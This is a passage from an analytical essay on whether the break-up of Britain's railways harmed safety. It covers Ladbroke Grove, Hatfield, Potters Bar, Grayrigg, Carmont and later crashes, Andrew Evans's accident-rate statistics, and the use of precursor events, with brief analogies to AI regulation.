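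Cullen criticised Railtrack more than the signaller on duty. The signallers had not been properly trained for this emergency, and their managers had let the habit of waiting develop. An immediate radio call might have slowed the Thames train and made the collision less severe, but there was so little time that nobody can be sure it would have prevented the collision. The habit also had a reasonable origin, because stopping every train near Paddington for an overrun of a few metres would have caused long delays, and waiting had almost never done harm before.

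### What the inspectorate knew

The Railway Inspectorate, part of the HSE, knew that trains were passing red signals unusually often near Paddington, and its inspectors had raised this with Railtrack. Unlike Forster, the HSE could serve a legal notice requiring a company to improve something or stop using it. Within days of the collision, it served such a notice to stop Railtrack from using SN109.

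Vic Coleman, the chief inspector, accepted at the inquiry that the inspectorate should have done more. He blamed a shortage of staff, a lack of vigour in following up problems, and too much trust in the companies. That trust fitted the way the system worked. The HSE had accepted Railtrack's safety case, which explained how the company managed risks such as SPADs, so an inspector who heard that Railtrack was studying SN109 had some grounds for thinking that it would deal with the signal. In fact, Railtrack was carrying out studies instead of deciding what to do about it.

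The table sets out where each warning came to a halt.

| Warning | Who held it | Who needed it | Why it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AWS on the Southall express was faulty | Great Western's drivers and depot staff | Great Western managers who could repair, turn or cancel the train | The depot did not cure the fault, and no manager treated it as a reason to change the train |
| The express was running with no AWS | The driver | Railtrack's signaller | Railtrack's rules let the train run as normal |
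| Eight trains had passed SN109 at red | Railtrack | A signal sighting committee | Railtrack did not convene one |
| Great Western considered SN109 dangerous | Alison Forster at Great Western | Railtrack managers who could change the signal | Railtrack gave no satisfactory answer, and Great Western had no power to insist |
| SN109 was a multi-SPAD signal | Railtrack and Thames Trains | Michael Hodder | Thames Trains did not include it in his training |
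| The Thames train had passed SN109 | The signaller at Slough | The drivers of both trains | Signallers were in the habit of waiting for a driver to stop |
| SPADs were frequent around Paddington | The Railway Inspectorate | Senior inspectors who could order changes | The inspectorate trusted Railtrack to deal with them |

Only some of these failures happened at an interface between organisations. The clearest example is Forster's letter, which reached the right company but went no further. Knowledge of the AWS fault stayed within Great Western, and the history of SN109 circulated repeatedly within Railtrack. Railtrack warned Thames Trains about Hodder's route, but the warning did not get from the company's managers to Hodder, their trainee.

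### Was the break-up to blame?

Some of the causes of the Ladbroke Grove crash were older than privatisation. British Rail chose the layout, with its six two-way lines and crowded gantries. It did not set the points beyond SN109 to send a train that passed the signal at red onto a safe line, a precaution known as flank protection. Its warning system, used across the whole network, sounded the same horn for yellow and red signals. The decision not to fit ATP nationally also began with British Rail, and the first of the eight SPADs at SN109 happened while it still ran the line.

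When Cullen's Part 1 report came out, Railway Gazette wrote that the unsafe layout adopted in 1989–92 "appears to be the root cause". The layout explains well why drivers misread SN109, but it does much less to explain why the signal was still there, with no change that mattered, six years after the first SPAD. Engineers often discover faults in a new layout once trains are using it, and a properly run railway learns of those faults from its drivers and fixes them. Railtrack had owned these tracks for five and a half of those six years.

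The opposite view is that a bad signal led to deaths because of the break-up. A critic in The Independent, writing about this inquiry, thought that contracts had replaced a shared habit of coordination, and the history of SN109 gives the argument some support. Under British Rail, the manager whose drivers kept passing the signal and the engineer who could move it had a common boss who could order them to fix the problem. Forster and Railtrack's engineers had no common boss. The break-up also meant that Railtrack would bear the cost of altering the signal and any disruption during the work, while much of the benefit would go to the operators' passengers and staff.

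But this argument holds only if the common boss would have acted. British Rail had not always done so, as the collision at Clapham Junction had shown. Railtrack also did not need anyone's permission to convene a sighting committee. It owned the signal, employed the signallers and held the record of SPADs. A single company failed to act on what it already knew, and a merged railway with the same managers could have done the same. Still, in a merged railway, an operating manager who got no answer from the engineers could have taken the complaint higher.

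Neither inquiry identified the break-up itself as the cause. The causes Uff listed for Southall were all things that the driver, Great Western or Railtrack had failed to do. Thompsons Solicitors explain that Cullen's remit allowed him to examine the implications of privatisation but not who should own the railways. In Part 2 he took seriously the evidence that having so many companies made it harder to manage risks that crossed their boundaries. He recommended new safety institutions for the divided industry but did not propose reunifying it.

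Given his remit, the absence of such a proposal is weak evidence that he thought the structure sound. The findings about what individual companies did are much stronger, because they rest on documents and on witnesses who had to answer questions in public. They support a narrower charge against the break-up than its critics usually made, which is that it left the people most exposed to the danger at SN109 with no way to make Railtrack act, while the inspectorate, which could have forced Railtrack to act, was relying on it to do so unprompted. The break-up did not create that danger or hide it from Railtrack, which could have removed it.

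## Maintenance by contract: Hatfield, Potters Bar and the return of work in-house

Railtrack held its own records of what happened at SN109, but it depended on contractors to tell it the condition of its rails. They inspected the rails, judged their condition and repaired them. On 17 October 2000, a year after Ladbroke Grove, a rail shattered under a London to Leeds express near Hatfield, in Hertfordshire, killing four people and injuring more than 70. Railtrack then slowed trains all over the country because it did not know where else a rail might shatter, and within a year the company was in administration.

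### What Railtrack bought

Railtrack inherited its maintenance contracts. To make British Rail's local engineering units attractive to buyers, the government gave each one a multi-year contract for the track it already looked after. Firms such as Balfour Beatty bought the staff, the machines and the contract together. Railtrack paid each contractor a largely fixed sum, which fell a little every year on the assumption that a private owner would find savings. The contractor had to keep the track up to Railtrack's standards and also inspected it to check that it met them.

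Railtrack chose the sites for track renewal and paid companies such as Jarvis for each job. A company could start work only when Railtrack closed the line, a closure that railway staff call a possession. Possessions disrupted trains, which cost Railtrack money.

Suppose a maintenance patrol found a rail that looked worn. Checking it more often would cost the contractor money without raising its fee, but if the contractor recommended a new rail, Railtrack would pay for it. A contractor could therefore gain by inspecting too little or by asking for new rails too readily, and Railtrack could find out only by sending someone who understood rails to look.

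The Health and Safety Commission's *Recommendations by the Hatfield Investigation Board* (2002), from the board that oversaw the official inquiry, asked Railtrack to make sure its maintenance contracts contained no "perverse incentive" that could harm the track. Six years after the maintenance units were sold, the board also had to ask Railtrack to start installing systems that would let it see basic facts, such as how many defects there were and whether patrols had walked the track as planned, and keep those records when a contractor left.

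An owner that knows enough to specify a job and check the contractor's work is sometimes called an informed customer. Roger Kemp, an engineer who had spent much of his career with train manufacturers, used the term in a lecture on what the nuclear industry could learn from the railways, *Safety regulation of new nuclear power stations built for private operators* (Kemp, 2005). He pointed out that the 1994 safety case system assumed train operators were informed customers for their trains, when only the manufacturers understood them. He argued that some organisation had to hold the "know why" of a design as well as the "know how", and still have the original calculations 30 years later. Firms that build on AI models they cannot examine have a similar problem.

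British Rail had the expertise to judge work on its own track. Its Railway Technical Centre in Derby studied rail fatigue in the 1970s, and every department could call on the centre's experts. Much of this knowledge went to the contractors at privatisation. Kemp's *Revisiting the causes of the Hatfield Rail Crash* quotes the 2006 final official report on the Railtrack staff who were supposed to check the contractors' work. One manager could not follow discussions of track work because they were too technical. Another, whose job description asked for excellent knowledge of railway engineering safety, told investigators, "I do not have knowledge of railway engineering nor railway safety".

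### How rails crack

A train wheel touches the rail over an area about the size of a small coin. Each passing wheel puts the steel there under great stress, and after a very large number of passes, small cracks can open at or just below the surface. This is called rolling contact fatigue, or gauge corner cracking when the cracks form on the rounded inner edge of the rail's head. The cracks start as hairlines and grow at a shallow angle, and bits of the surface may flake off. Some cracks then turn downwards. According to Kemp, a crack moves slowly through the hardened outer layer of the rail and much faster through the core.

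Most broken rails do not derail a train, because the wheels roll over the small gap. A rail with many cracks close together is far more dangerous, since it can shatter and leave the wheels with nothing to run on.

Patrols looked for cracks by eye, and contractors tested rails with ultrasound. A probe sends a pulse of sound down into the rail. In an undamaged rail the echo comes back from the bottom, but a crack reflects it sooner. The standard test ran the probe along the middle of the rail's head, some way from the corner where these cracks begin. A second test ran it about 10 millimetres closer to the corner, and from April 1997 Railtrack required this test wherever someone had found gauge corner cracking. A rail at Hemel Hempstead broke after passing every inspection the standard required. It had not had the second test because nobody had seen cracks there. Shallow cracks could also deflect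 the pulse and hide deeper ones.

These details come from the High Court judgment in *Midland Mainline Ltd. & Ors v Commercial Union Assurance Company Ltd* (Steel, 2003), on whether insurers had to compensate train operators for the disruption after Hatfield. Steel set out Railtrack's internal letters and minutes at length, but stressed that he was not criticising the company's procedures. Railtrack's engineers had been writing to each other about gauge corner cracking for five years before the accident. *Why Rails Crack?*, an article by railway engineers in *Ingenia*, says few people had heard of it before then, which may be true of the public.

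In December 1995 one of them warned colleagues that such cracks had broken rails at three places in 1988 and derailed trains at two of them. In December 1999 David Ventry, who was in charge of managing the track, wrote that defects of this type were "rapidly increasing" on the busiest and fastest routes and would break rails if allowed to develop. The following March, some engineers feared that the problem was getting out of control, but their meeting put off discussing it until April. By July they had a count of 917 broken rails for 1999/2000, about 20 per cent more than the year before. The Railway Inspectorate was worried too. The Independent reported that at the end of June its chief inspector, Vic Coleman, wrote to Gerald Corbett, Railtrack's chief executive, about broken rails and track quality.

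On 26 September 2000 a Railtrack manager, Simon Hardy, circulated a paper proposing definite rules. If a crack was longer than 30 millimetres, the contractor should clamp the rail and replace it within seven days. If clamping was impossible, trains should slow to 20 miles an hour and the contractor should replace the rail within 36 hours. Railtrack made very similar rules compulsory on 19 October, two days after the Hatfield crash.

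### The rail at Welham Green

The rail that broke was on a curve at Welham Green, just south of Hatfield. North Mymms History Project's *The 'Welham Green curve'* (2023), which draws on a book by Adrian Gray, says the rails there were laid in 1995 to replace a set from 1982. The 1995 rails lasted even less time. At the trial that followed, the prosecution argued that the need to replace the broken rail had been clear for 21 months, that is, since January 1999.

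In late 1999 a problem with a rail at Durham alarmed Railtrack's engineers, who reviewed the whole East Coast Main Line early in 2000. They put the curves at Hatfield and Welham Green among their highest priorities. The plan was to replace the Hatfield rails first and start at Welham Green in May. Engineers then decided that Welham Green was urgent and moved the job forward to April. New rails arrived on 28 April, but the work at Hatfield overran and the Welham Green job was postponed. The new rails lay beside the old ones for almost six months while people suggested dates as late as the start of 2001. By October, Steel says, the work was due to begin in six weeks.

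Balfour Beatty's staff inspected the curve every week during this time. An express train would reach them four seconds after coming into view, so they often stayed on the path beside the track, where they could easily miss hairline cracks in the rail.

The investigation board concluded that the derailment happened because a train ran at the permitted speed over a rail already identified as being in poor condition, when someone should have either replaced the rail or imposed a lower speed limit. Lowering the limit doesn't require a new rail or closing the line for engineering work, but it delays every train. Gray, citing the final official report, says that Railtrack was biased towards punctuality and markedly reluctant to slow trains down.

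The 12.10 train from King's Cross reached the curve at 115 miles an hour. A 35-metre length of rail broke into more than 300 pieces, the next 44 metres stayed intact, and the 54 metres after that shattered. The locomotive and first two coaches stayed on the track, but the buffet car, where all the deaths occurred, hit two of the structures that carried the overhead wires.

Railtrack immediately accepted responsibility for the delay in replacing the rail. The official investigation found that Balfour Beatty had failed to manage the rail's inspection and maintenance, and that Railtrack had failed to manage Balfour Beatty. The judge who fined Balfour Beatty £10 million in 2005 called its conduct one of the worst cases of industrial negligence he had seen in a high-risk industry, according to The Independent's *£13.5m fines for 'negligence' before Hatfield crash*. Balfour Beatty blamed a systemic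 failure of the industry.

Balfour Beatty's patrols saw the rail every week, Jarvis had the job of replacing it, and Railtrack decided when the line could close. A patrol that knew new rails were already lying beside the track had some reason to think someone else was dealing with the problem. This partly supports Balfour Beatty's argument, though it is a poor excuse. Only Railtrack was in a position to see that nobody was dealing with the problem.

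Kemp looks much further back, attributing the widespread cracking of rails to decades of separate decisions about trains and track. The coaches on the Hatfield express had suspensions more than twice as stiff as those of the previous generation, so their wheels pushed harder along the rail on curves. The locomotive could pull more than twice as hard as a power car from the 1970s. Many of the devices that greased wheels on curves did not work, and privatisation had left it unclear whether the train operator or Railtrack should maintain them. Each change had its own justification, but nobody checked their combined effect on the rails.

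Kemp argues that under British Rail the chairman was ultimately accountable for all of this, while after privatisation nobody below the transport department was. He admits that British Rail never put rail fatigue into its specifications for trains either. He also declares an interest, as a former engineering director of the company that built the locomotive. His account explains well why the rail cracked, but it is less help in explaining why trains were still running over it at full speed after engineers had found the problem and ordered the new rail.

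### Slowing the whole network

Railtrack had known about the cracks at Welham Green but not how bad they were, and it had the same problem at many other places. On the night of the crash it ordered speed cuts wherever rail with gauge corner cracking was already listed for renewal. Trains had to slow to 20 miles an hour where pieces of the rail's surface were breaking away, and by a third at the other listed sites. Two days later it ordered inspections, which soon found far more cracks than anyone had expected. On 24 October Railtrack relaxed some of the new rules, partly because so many sudden speed limits were themselves a risk.

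Steel gives these figures for the months that followed:

| Date | Cracked sites found so far | Speed restrictions still in place |
|---|---|---|
| 5 November 2000 | 2,829 | 533 |
| 30 November 2000 | 3,732 | 572 |
| 12 January 2001 | 4,953 | 441 |
| 21 May 2001 | 6,821 | 151 |

The whole network would normally have had 150 to 200 emergency speed restrictions in a four-week period. Timetables allowed for one or two on a journey, and half a dozen could severely disrupt a service. A late train also held up others at junctions and left its crew in the wrong place for their next job. Central Trains planned to cancel 10 of its 16 daily services north of Crewe for 12 weeks.

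Tom Winsor, then the Rail Regulator, wrote to Railtrack on 29 November that, six weeks after the crash, it still did not seem to understand the scale of the problem. It had tested only 600 of the 1,409 sites with moderate or light cracking. In January he used his powers over Railtrack's licence to order a proper recovery plan. A near-normal timetable returned in May.

That January, Railway Gazette reported that Railtrack expected the recovery to cost £580 million. Compensation to passenger and freight operators accounted for £400 million of this, more than twice the £180 million for new rails, switches and crossings.

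Some of the speed limits were probably an overreaction. But a rail awaiting replacement had just shattered, and Railtrack had no reliable list of the others that might do the same. With better records, Railtrack could have slowed trains only at the worst places. The investigation board later recommended a database covering the condition of every rail on the network, with a deadline for each repair.

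### Potters Bar

After Hatfield, Railtrack did not renew Balfour Beatty's maintenance contract for the East Coast Main Line, and Jarvis took over the work. According to The Independent, Jarvis had been seen as a rescuer. On 10 May 2002 a train from King's Cross to King's Lynn derailed at Potters Bar, a few miles south of Welham Green, and seven people died.

The fault was in a set of points, the mechanism that moves trains from one track to another. Points have two tapered rails that slide sideways together. Metal rods called stretcher bars keep the rails the right distance apart, and nuts hold the bars in place. The points moved under the train as it travelled at 97 miles an hour, according to the Office of Rail and Road, today's rail regulator. The first three coaches continued past the station. The fourth broke away, flipped into the air, hit a bridge and came to rest wedged under the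 platform canopy.

Investigators found that four nuts had come off the points. Jarvis suggested sabotage, and had some reason to, because its staff had inspected the points on 1 May and a patrol had walked over them the day before the crash. If the points were in order on 1 May, it was hard to see how they could have come apart in nine days without anyone noticing.

But not everything had been in order on 1 May. The Irish Times' *Report shows bolts were loose before rail crash* describes how Jarvis's own workers found two of the nuts detached that day and put them back. The HSE also checked a sample of nuts on other points in the area and found that a fifth were not fully tight. Poor maintenance explains both findings, whereas sabotage would explain the second only if someone had loosened nuts across the area.

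In 2005 the Rail Safety and Standards Board, an industry body, published the results of its own inquiry, which could not establish exactly how the stretcher bars had come loose. Public Finance's *Inquiry finds flawed maintenance most likely cause of Potters Bar train crash* (2005) reports that the inquiry found no conclusive evidence of any one cause but pointed to faulty maintenance procedures. Building reported that the board thought sabotage "highly unlikely" but could not rule it out.

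After Hatfield, Railtrack changed the contractor but continued to contract out maintenance. At Potters Bar, one company maintained the points, inspected them and gave the first explanation when they failed.

### Railtrack's end and the return of maintenance

Railtrack was already in administration by the time of the Potters Bar crash. The cost of Hatfield had added to a large overspend on rebuilding the West Coast Main Line, and the company needed more and more public money. In October 2001 Stephen Byers, the transport secretary, refused to keep paying, and the High Court placed Railtrack in railway administration, a form of insolvency designed to keep the trains running. Network Rail, a new company with no shareholders, took over a year later. In 2014 the government formally took it into the public sector.

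At first the plan was to supervise contractors better. In July 2002 a minister told Parliament that Railtrack's chief executive was working on ways to manage and monitor their work better (Hansard, 2002). But supervising them properly would have meant rebuilding much of the expertise that Railtrack had lost, while still paying the contractors for theirs. In October 2003 Network Rail decided to take all routine maintenance back in-house, and thousands of workers moved onto its payroll over the following year. Contractors still did most of the renewal work.

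Ian McAllister, Network Rail's chairman, said in 2005 that the company had moved from "find and fix" to "predict and prevent", as The Engineer reported. Broken rails fell by 93 per cent, from 952 in 2000 to 68 in 2021/22, according to Hazell in the trade magazine Rail Engineer.

In-house maintenance was not the only reason for this improvement. Railtrack had brought in stricter rules for inspecting and repairing cracked rails straight after Hatfield. Network Rail then replaced and ground rails more intensively than either Railtrack or British Rail had, which required new machinery and, by Kemp's figures, a tripling of the railway's subsidy. Contractors might also have done better with that much more money, but an owner with its own track engineers was much better placed to decide where to spend it.

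### Grayrigg and Carmont

On 23 February 2007 a London to Glasgow express derailed on faulty points at Grayrigg, in Cumbria. Margaret Masson, 84, died, and 86 other people were injured, 28 of them seriously. Network Rail owned the points and its own staff maintained them. The stretcher bars had failed, as they had at Potters Bar.

The Rail Accident Investigation Branch's *Derailment at Grayrigg, 23 February 2007* (2008) traces how the points deteriorated. Network Rail's staff had missed an inspection that might have caught the problem. SHP Online's *Design flaw and inspection failure caused Grayrigg derailment* quotes the investigators' broader criticism that Network Rail had "an incomplete understanding" of how stretcher bars worked and how to inspect and maintain them. Nearly five years after Potters Bar, Network Rail employed the people who tightened the nuts but had not fully worked out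 why the bars failed, so in Kemp's terms it had recovered more of the know-how than the know-why.

Bringing the work in-house did make it easier to see who was responsible. Kemp cites Grayrigg as an accident where the legal idea of a single duty holder works well, because investigators quickly traced the cause to badly maintained points. Network Rail, which had no contractor to blame, accepted responsibility and apologised.

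On 12 August 2020, two inches of rain fell in about three hours at Carmont, in Aberdeenshire, and washed gravel out of a drain and onto the railway. A passenger train hit the gravel and derailed, killing three people. The contractor Carillion had installed the drain for Network Rail in 2011 and 2012. The drain ran along the edge of a field and then steeply down to the track. RailStaff reports that Carillion did not build it as designed. Carillion had also raised a low bank of earth that was not in the plans, which steered water towards the steep section.

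Rain that heavy was expected about once in a hundred years and would have severely tested even a well-built drain. But Network Rail had had eight years to find out what Carillion had built. According to The Herald, the landowner complained to both companies after the work finished about surface water beside the drain, and neither followed it up. Network Rail later admitted that it had failed to ensure the drain was properly built, handed over, inspected and maintained, and that it had not slowed the train or warned the driver about the conditions. By then Carillion had collapsed, and in 2023 a court fined Network Rail £6.7 million.

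## Did dividing the railway make it less safe?

The accidents at Southall, Ladbroke Grove, Hatfield and Potters Bar killed 49 people in under five years, and many people blamed privatisation. But British Rail had fatal accidents too, so to judge whether the break-up made the railway less safe, one has to estimate how many accidents British Rail would have had if it had not been divided.

In *Rail safety and rail privatisation in Britain* (2007), Andrew Evans, a professor of transport risk management at Imperial College London, analysed almost all fatal railway accidents from 1967 to 2003, along with the most important non-fatal train accidents. He found no evidence that privatisation had made the railway less safe.

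### Where British Rail was heading

From 1967 to 1993 British Rail had 71 fatal train collisions, derailments and overruns (most overruns are trains that hit the buffers at the end of the line), or 2.6 a year. From 1994 to 2003, after privatisation, there were nine, or 0.9 a year. The fall alone doesn't show that privatisation made the railway safer, because British Rail had been getting safer for decades as its equipment and management improved, and the new companies inherited those improvements.

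Evans therefore compared the privatised railway's record with British Rail's earlier trend. He fitted a curve to the British Rail years, in which the expected number of accidents in year t is α × k × e^(βt). Here k is the distance trains ran that year, α is the accident rate per unit of distance when t is zero, and β is the yearly rate of change in that accident rate. For fatal train accidents, β was about −5 per cent a year, which would cut the accident rate by 64 per cent over 20 years. Evans then extended the curve beyond 1993 to estimate how many accidents British Rail would have had if it had kept improving at the same pace.

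This is a demanding standard, because it assumes that British Rail would have kept improving, when it might have run out of money or of easy things to fix. But other railways did keep improving. *The economics of railway safety* (Evans, 2013) reports that the rate of fatal train accidents in the European Union fell by 6.3 per cent a year between 1990 and 2009. Japan's rate for all train accidents fell by 6.5 per cent a year between 1971 and 2006. These railways had different owners and structures, so it is reasonable to suppose that British Rail would have kept improving too.

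### What Evans found

Evans repeated his British results in *Safety and Regulatory Reform of Railways* (2010), an international review he wrote for a research centre of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a body of mostly rich countries. The figures below come from that review and cover the nine or ten years after the break-up.

| Kind of accident | Yearly change in rate under British Rail | Expected | Actual | Difference (standard error) |
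|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal accidents to individuals, such as a person hit by a train (not trespassers) | −3.6% | 319 | 209 | −110 (26) |
| Fatal train collisions, derailments and overruns | −5.0% | 10.8 | 9 | −1.8 (5.0) |
| Fatal collisions between trains and road vehicles | −1.5% | 43.5 | 28 | −15.5 (11.4) |
| Significant train accidents, mostly non-fatal | −4.3% | 1,146 | 915 | −231 (55) |

Every kind of accident was less common than expected. The standard error measures how far chance and uncertainty in the curve might have moved the result, and chance is an unlikely explanation for a difference of more than about twice its standard error. The differences for individuals and for significant train accidents are well over that threshold, although the figures for significant train accidents also include metros, which were not part of the break-up.

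The result for fatal train accidents is much weaker. Nine is fewer than 10.8, but with a standard error of 5.0, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 fewer accidents to 8 more. Evans later called his results strong evidence against the idea that privatisation made safety worse. That is fair for the common kinds of accident, but the rare disasters people were arguing about were too few to show whether privatisation had made them more likely.

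But more people died in train accidents than Evans expected: 59 rather than about 40. Of these, 31 died at Ladbroke Grove. He saw no specific link between privatisation and the severity of that collision, because British Rail would have been running the same types of train. Only three accidents between 1967 and 2003 killed more than 30 people, two in 27 years under British Rail and one in ten years after privatisation. That is far too few to compare the two periods. Chance could easily have produced the 19 extra deaths.

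Evans's starting date might also matter. Five of the nine accidents happened between 1994 and 1996, when the government was still selling the companies. If the break-up caused harm gradually, for example as Railtrack lost engineering knowledge, that harm should have appeared in the later years. But the accident rate was roughly on British Rail's trend from 1994 to 1998 and below it from 1999 to 2003.

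### Wolmar's case

The journalist Christian Wolmar argued in a 2001 book that privatisation was to blame for particular accidents, especially Ladbroke Grove and Hatfield. He worked from detailed accounts of them and concluded that they would not have happened under British Rail.

Evans accepts that this is plausible, though nobody can prove it. But he argues that it does not settle whether the railway became more dangerous, because British Rail might have had other accidents instead. Nobody investigates the accidents that a reorganisation prevents, so anyone who judges it by the accidents that happened will tend to think it made things worse.

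Wolmar and Evans can both be right. The case for blaming privatisation is strongest for Hatfield, where Railtrack had handed inspection to a contractor and lost much of the expertise it needed to check the work. Those changes could have caused the derailment while other changes prevented an accident elsewhere. For example, the Railway Inspectorate grew from about 35 staff in the 1980s to about 70 by the end of March 1994, partly to prepare for privatisation and partly because of earlier accidents. Evans measured the combined effect of everything that changed, so his figures cannot separate the effect of splitting up the railway from that of doubling the number of inspectors. For the same reason, he does not claim that privatisation made the railway safer.

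A person deciding whether to travel by train in 2001 needed to know the total risk, but that figure was little help to anyone redesigning the maintenance contracts, who needed to know why the rail at Hatfield was still in use.

### Japan and the United States

Japan is one of the few other countries with accident records long and consistent enough for this kind of comparison. It privatised its national railway in 1987 and had 331 train accidents over the next 20 years, compared with the 452 expected from the earlier trend. The difference of 121 has a standard error of 70, so it could be due to chance. Evans got a similar result when he left out the high-speed Shinkansen lines, which have very few accidents and carried a growing share of the traffic.

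However, Japan sold its railway largely without separating the track from the trains, so its record is little help in judging the part of the British scheme that caused the most concern. A count of accidents also gives each one the same weight. One of the 331 was the derailment of a commuter train at Amagasaki, near Osaka, in April 2005, which killed 107 people.

The main American railways were private companies that owned their track and ran their own trains, yet in the 1960s they neglected the track. They were short of money and running heavier freight cars, and derailments from broken rails rose sharply. Between 1970 and 1980 the federal government gave them more freedom over prices and traffic, strengthened the safety regulator and paid for improvements to level crossings. Deaths among staff, crossing users and trespassers then fell. The economist Ian Savage, whose work the OECD review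 summarises, thought the railways' better finances had let them invest in track and trains, while the regulator made sure that they did.

Other researchers have looked for more evidence and found very little. Rune Elvik, a Norwegian safety researcher, found 25 usable studies of transport deregulation, but only two were about railways, one by Savage and one by Evans. Egan and colleagues searched for studies of privatisation and health or safety in any industry in the developed world since 1945. From more than 13,000 titles they kept 11 studies, only one of them on railways, also by Evans. They wrote that much of the debate had taken place "in an empirical void". Several European countries also separated track from trains, but the EU's common accident statistics began only in 2004, too late to show how safe their railways had been before. The statistical case that Britain's break-up did no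 overall harm therefore rests largely on Evans's work.

### The record since 2003

After Potters Bar, fatal train accidents almost stopped. One person died in the derailment at Grayrigg in 2007, and nobody died in another train collision, derailment or overrun on the national network for more than 13 years. *Fatal Train Accidents on Britain's Main Line Railways* (Evans, 2020) updates the accident data to the end of 2019.

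| Period | Fatal train accidents | Accidents per billion train-kilometres |
|---|---|---|
| 1967–71 | 25 | 11.1 |
| 1972–76 | 14 | 6.4 |
| 1977–81 | 10 | 4.7 |
| 1982–86 | 11 | 5.5 |
| 1987–91 | 10 | 4.7 |
| 1992–96 | 6 | 2.8 |
| 1997–2001 | 3 | 1.2 |
| 2002–06 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 2007–11 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 2012–16 | 0 | 0 |
| 2017–19 | 0 | 0 |

Over the whole period the rate fell by 7.4 per cent a year, faster than under British Rail. The Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) contributed to the fall. Trains passing red signals caused about four fatal accidents a decade until the end of the 1990s, but none for 25 years after Ladbroke Grove.

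Some risk remained after twelve years without a fatal accident. Evans estimated it from the end of his fitted curve, which gave 0.289 fatal accidents per billion train-kilometres. Trains ran 0.603 billion kilometres in 2019, so the estimate for that year was 0.289 × 0.603, or about 0.17 fatal accidents, which is one every six years or so. At an average of 3.96 deaths per accident, this rate implies about 0.7 deaths a year.

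Then, in August 2020, the derailment at Carmont killed three people, and two more fatal accidents followed.

On the evening of 21 October 2024, a train from Shrewsbury should have stopped in a passing loop at Talerddig, in mid Wales, so that a train coming the other way on the single line could pass. It slid through the loop, ran about 1,080 metres past its stopping place and hit the other train head-on, and one passenger died.

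The Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), which investigates accidents but does not assign blame, found several causes in its *Report 08/2026* (2026). The rails on the approach were slippery, though not exceptionally so for October, and the train was going too fast for the grip available. Its automatic sander, which drops sand on the rails to help the wheels grip, did not work, probably because of electrical faults, and the driver did not use the emergency sander. Beyond the loop, the line was even more slippery and ran steeply downhill, and there was no equipment to keep a runaway train off the single line.

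RAIB addressed its nine recommendations to Network Rail, the train operator, the leasing company Angel Trains and the Rail Safety and Standards Board (RSSB). Its chief inspector, Andrew Hall, said some of the factors involved how parts of the railway system interacted. Stopping a train on a slippery rail still depended on several organisations thirty years after the break-up. A single company might not have prevented the collision, since British Rail's trains also slid on wet leaves.

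RAIB published that report on 18 June 2026. The next day, a train from Nottingham to London stopped unexpectedly near Elstow, just south of Bedford. Railnews' *Bedford crash train had passed red signal* (2026) reports that a fault in the train's Automatic Warning System (AWS) had applied the brakes. Another East Midlands Railway train, from Corby, then ran into the back of it. The Corby train's driver, Shaun Burton, died. About 257 people were on the two trains, and Vibe 107.6's *Train driver who died in crash that injured 100 passed red signal* puts the number injured at 162.

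Black Cat Radio's *RAIB issues interim report into the train crash near Elstow* (2026) reproduces the interim report that RAIB issued on 1 October. Film from a camera on the Corby train shows that the signal protecting the stationary train was correctly red. The Corby train passed the signal at about 58 miles an hour while accelerating. The driver first braked about ten seconds before the collision, at 76 miles an hour, and the train hit the stationary train at about 50. RAIB has not yet established why the train passed the signal. In June it could not say what warning the driver had received from the AWS in his cab. The last fatal accident in Evans's list in which a train passed a red signal and hit one ahead of it on the same line was at Eccles, near Manchester, in 1984.

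### Are three accidents too many?

Three fatal accidents in just under seven years, after none in more than 13, might suggest that the railway is becoming more dangerous. Evans's estimate offers a way to check. At 0.174 accidents a year, seven years should bring about 1.2. If accidents happen independently and at random, the chances are:

- none: 30 per cent
- one: 36 per cent
- two: 22 per cent
- three or more: 12 per cent

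So a railway exactly as safe as Evans estimated would have a run this bad about one time in eight. If the risk had kept falling by 7.4 per cent a year after 2019, the expected number would be about 0.9, and the chance of three or more would be between 6 and 7 per cent. Neither result is strong evidence that the railway has become more dangerous, though neither rules it out. The choice of period also matters, because people are more likely to do this sum just after an accident. There have been three fatal accidents in the almost 19 years since the start of 2008, or 0.16 a year, which is very close to Evans's estimate.

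The calculation is valid only if the count covers the same kinds of accident as Evans's. He counted collisions, derailments and overruns on the running lines of the national network, and put collisions with road vehicles in a separate class. The death of a van driver at Bax level crossing in Kent in July 2025 is therefore excluded, as are the deaths of pedestrians on crossings and track workers hit by trains. RAIB must investigate any collision or derailment of trains that kills someone, so its investigations are a good check on the count. In October 2026 it began investigating a buffer collision at Liverpool Street station in London and a freight derailment at Barking. Its notices about them mention no deaths. A death in either would bring the total to four, and the chance of four or more is under 4 per cent.

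Most deaths on the railway fall outside this count. In the year to March 2025, 14 passengers or other members of the public, two workers and 22 trespassers died in accidents or other incidents across all of Britain's rail networks, according to ORR's *Rail safety* (2025). Another 293 people died in suicides or suspected suicides on the main line. By Evans's estimate for 2019, even collisions with road vehicles kill about three times as many people a year as train accidents do.

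Suppose that a badly designed reform doubled the rate of fatal train accidents from 0.174 a year to 0.348. Over ten years, the expected number would rise from 1.7 to 3.5. A cautious regulator might wait for five accidents before concluding that the risk had risen, since the chance of that many at the old rate is only about 3 per cent. But even at the doubled rate, the chance of five or more is only 27 per cent, so the regulator would probably miss the change. A decade without a fatal accident would also be weak evidence that safety had improved, because there is an 18 per cent chance of that at the old rate.

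Governments change safety structures before there have been enough disasters to judge them by. None of the rail safety bodies that Britain set up in 1994 still existed in the same form by 2008.

### Counting what comes before an accident

Regulators therefore also count precursors, events that usually do no harm but could lead to a serious accident. These include signals passed at danger (SPADs), broken rails, broken wheels, overheated axle bearings and staff not following operating rules. They also include "wrong-side failures", in which equipment fails in a way that leaves it unsafe, such as a signal showing green when it should be red. Regulators can also track how much of the network has automatic train protection, or how many planned safety audits a company has carried out.

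Precursors such as broken rails are useful because they are common. Suppose about 900 rails break on a network in a normal year. If the breaks were independent, chance would typically change the count by only about 40 from one year to the next. Cold weather can break many rails in the same winter, so the actual variation is less clear, but a rise of 200 would be worth investigating after a single year.

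Precursors are harder to count reliably than deaths. Elvik points out that a company reporting many incidents may care more about safety than one reporting few. A driver who fears punishment may keep quiet about a near miss, and a campaign to encourage reporting can make a railway look more dangerous while it is getting safer. Evans left precursors out of his comparison for this reason. Any regulator, including those now collecting reports of AI incidents, has this problem if it relies on companies to report their own failures. One remedy is to check the reports. According to RSSB's *Risk and Safety Intelligence Updates* (2026), the board gave 33 organisations scorecards in February 2026 on the quality of the safety data they supply.

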